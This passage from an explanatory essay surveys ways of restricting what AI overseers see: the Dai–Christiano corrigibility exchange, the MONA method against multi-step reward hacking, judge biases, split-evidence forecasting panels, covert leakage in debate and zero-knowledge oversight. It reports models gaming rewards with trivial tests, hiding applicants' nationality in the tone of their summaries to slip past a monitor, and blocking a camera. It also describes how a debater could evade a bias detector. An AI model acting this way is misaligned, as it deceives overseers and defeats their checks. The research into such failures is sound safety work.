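Wei Dai objected to this in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, where corrigibility means roughly being helpful and keeping the user in control. Translators can't explain much of what they know about a language, and can use that knowledge only when they read whole sentences. Dai argues that understanding a request works the same way. People notice that a sentence is ambiguous, or that a user would object to a plan, without knowing how they do it. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally. If a user asked a system trained by such an overseer to make money, it might hack into a bank because it hadn't learned that the user would think this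 wrong.

Christiano accepts that splitting loses some abilities. He writes that after enough splitting, the system may not know French at all and may only be able to recommend a dictionary. He hopes it could recover what it needs from outside sources, including human experts. Dai replied that this brings back the same choice, because long exchanges could corrupt the expert and short ones leave out whatever the expert can't put into words.

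In the discussion below Dai's post, Christiano also narrowed what he was promising. He regards the bank hack as a failure of competence, but would call it a failure of corrigibility if the system had hidden the hack to stop its user from correcting it. He wants small inputs to prevent failures of corrigibility, and expects the system to get better at modelling its user as more copies work together. Dai asked why people should carry out such mechanical steps when a programmer could write them as an algorithm. Christiano answered that even people restricted to small inputs can express far more than hand-written code can. He called the objection reasonable but not decisive. Dai added a note to the post saying they had used "corrigibility" differently.

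Christiano also thought a low-bandwidth overseer could classify images, and he thought this was shown by the game in which two players argue about a photograph and reveal a single pixel. A commenter on Saunders's post offered photographs of two people who look alike as a counterexample. Most people could learn to tell them apart but couldn't say how, so they couldn't break the task into claims about pixels. The restriction is most limiting for tasks that people do well but can't explain.

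### Rewarding a step before anyone sees the result

Ratings given after the outcome made the shopping chatbots more honest, but a system acting over many steps can influence the outcomes themselves, which is the reason to hide them from the supervisor. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as earning undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would have been enough alone.

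Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that would succeed later.

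Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, giving MONA and ordinary training the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better programs, judged by separate high-quality tests. The starting point was somewhat artificial. The model was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer.

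In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. With MONA, the model scored about as well as was possible without that information.

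The model had hidden the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers made her English and changed nothing else, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The monitor probably did not cause this, because the model still hid the nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

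The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but an agent trained with MONA and accurate approval pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to take more of its future rewards into account to complete the task. Even with very inaccurate approval, they found a planning horizon that gave good performance without reward hacking.

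The protection depends on basing the approval on something other than outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and based the approval on the outcome of that copy's decision. The model again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy's decisions depended on that tone.

A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder. MONA would probably not have taught the program that move, because no human overseer would have approved it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could still do only limited harm. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single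 step, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or flattering the user. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

### Removing cues that shouldn't matter

Model judges tend to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them, according to a 2023 study cited in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A system that competes for the judge's approval can learn to exploit these preferences.

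Order is the easiest of these cues to neutralise. Suppose a judge adds 10 percentage points to whichever answer it reads first. It gives answer A 65% when A comes first and 45% when A comes second. The average, 55%, is what the judge would have given without the bias. Averaging takes two judgements but doesn't hide any information about the answers from the judge.

Removing an author's name is just as easy, but the judge may still recognise the author's style. In the loan experiment, the writer of the text benefited from conveying the applicant's nationality to the decision-maker. The decision-maker was never shown the nationality, and the monitor found almost no mention of it, but it still determined many of the decisions. This kind of blinding works better against accidental cues than against cues that a system has learned to convey covertly. MONA worked in that experiment because it removed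 the reward for conveying them.

The version with the fixed decision-maker also shows that tone can sway a model judge that has never learned to read it as a code. But hiding tone or confidence can also remove useful information. The fact-checking assistant described earlier was wrong far more often when its confidence was low, so its confidence was useful to raters. A system rewarded for convincing its judge has an incentive to sound confident whether or not it is right, which makes its confidence a much weaker sign of accuracy.

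In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (July 2026), Li, Tao and colleagues had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini read the same documents, estimate the probability of an event, discuss it and estimate again. On one set of questions, forecasts were better when the copies exchanged arguments and sources but couldn't see each other's probabilities. The researchers think a visible probability acts as an anchor, pulling the other copies' estimates towards it without giving them a reason to change.

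### Giving each member of a panel different evidence

Li and colleagues designed their study mainly to test another restriction. Each question came with up to 20 documents. Every agent received the most relevant half, and the researchers divided the rest among the three agents. With 20 documents, each agent started with 13 or 14. When an agent cited one of its private documents, the others could read it in the next round.

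Averaging several forecasts helps only if the forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose that a share ρ of each agent's error comes from the common documents and the rest from its private ones, and that both sources are equally noisy and unrelated to each other. The correlation between two agents' errors is then

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

This is 1 when the agents share everything, so averaging doesn't help, and 0.5 when ρ = 0.5. Copies of one model also share its misconceptions, so dividing the documents reduces the correlation by less than the formula predicts.

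The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. PolyGym has 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and FutureX has 231 questions from another benchmark.

| What the agents received | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Divided documents, arguments only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Same documents, arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
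| Same documents, arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| No agents: always forecast the overall share of "yes" | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

When Li and colleagues tested changes to their system on PolyGym, giving every agent the same evidence caused the largest loss, from 0.1647 to 0.1815, and the only statistically significant one. But that change also let the agents see each other's probabilities. When they shared the evidence but not the probabilities, almost all of the loss disappeared. On FutureX, however, hiding the probabilities hardly helped, and dividing the documents made most of the difference. The study therefore supports both restrictions, but it doesn't show which one matters more or when.

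Dividing evidence is risky because an agent may overlook the importance of a private document and not cite it, in which case nobody else will see it. Two documents that matter only in combination may also start out with different agents. These agents were also cooperating, whereas a panel supervising a system that tries to mislead it might need every member to see the same warning sign.

### Correct verdicts that reveal something else

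A debater can win honestly and still influence what the judge believes about other matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms a view about the cause of the damage, which nobody debated.

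The analysis uses the doubly-efficient debate protocol, in which Alice states a probability for each step and Bob objects if it is too far off. A random draw with the stated probability then decides the step. Alice can shift every probability by a small amount Δ, upwards if the hidden hypothesis is true and downwards if it is false. One draw reveals almost nothing about the hypothesis, but over T steps the judge's information about it grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of the total.

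If K = 1, so that small errors in the judgements don't grow before they reach the final answer, shifts below 1/2,400 change Alice's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. Even with shifts of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The published constants can probably be improved, but they suggest that this method of leaking information needs very long debates. The analysis doesn't measure the many more ways a debater writing in ordinary language can choose and frame evidence.

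Holland and colleagues assume that Bob is honest, that the hypothesis is truly uncertain, and that the true probability at every step lies between 0.01 and 0.99. They measure how much the transcript reveals, whether or not the judge notices it.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob object when Alice's last W probabilities have been too high, or too low, on average. With W = 10,000 and K = 1, this detects a steady shift of 1/15,000. An honest Alice still wins a true case at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her probabilities by that much wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to check many more steps, and Alice could probably evade this test by alternating the direction of her shifts according to a code.

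### Keeping a secret from the judge

Sometimes the verdict depends on the hidden fact itself. A company may want to prove that its new drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests without revealing the molecule. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if it convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that some claims that depend on outside answers, such as laboratory results or human judgements, have no such proof.

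The possible results form a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The company claims that some row contains only passes. A dishonest company could pick any row and behave exactly as if all its results were passes. The judge can expose this only by running a test on that molecule, and to request the test the judge has to know which molecule it is. So however much time the judge has, a judge who can reliably catch the lie also learns the secret molecule when the claim is true.

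Debate doesn't help either. If both debaters know the molecule, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together are in the same position as a single judge, so the same proof applies.

The result assumes that the test outcomes are independent and random, and that the only way to check an answer is to ask for it again. Real molecules are more predictable, so a private proof may be possible for many practical claims. Chiesa and colleagues also show how to remove the second assumption. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the company can prove that it holds signed results showing that the molecule passed, and the judge never has to run a test. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and on the laboratory signing only genuine results and keeping its key safe.

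### A test for any restriction

The designer needs to know whether a proposed restriction removes a means of manipulation or a fact the verdict depends on. One check is to look for two situations that need different verdicts and that the judge can tell apart only without the restriction. If they exist, the restriction removes such a fact, and a better judge can't make up for it. Cutting a sentence into single words before translating it fails this check. Showing two answers in both orders passes. The signed laboratory results also pass, because a company without them can't produce the proof.

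Many restrictions remove some of each, so the designer also has to measure the effect by running the same judge with and without the restriction, on honest submissions and on submissions from a system trained to mislead it. Suppose a limit on explanations lowers the judge's accuracy on honest submissions from 90% to 82% and raises it on misleading ones from 50% to 75%. The limit then improves overall accuracy if more than about 24% of submissions are misleading. Training against the judge can raise the share of misleading submissions, so a limit that lowers overall accuracy at first may improve it later.

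Seeing an outcome can inform the supervisor or expose them to manipulation. A customer who discovers that a television isn't 8K has learned the deciding fact, and the chatbot couldn't have changed it. But a score from a camera that the agent can block gives the agent a means of manipulation. The designer therefore has to ask whether the system being judged could have altered the evidence.

Accuracy also depends on what the verdict is supposed to measure. In the loan experiment, nationality predicted the recorded answer perfectly, so hiding it made the decisions match those answers less often. The designers hid it anyway because they had decided that a fair decision must not depend on nationality.
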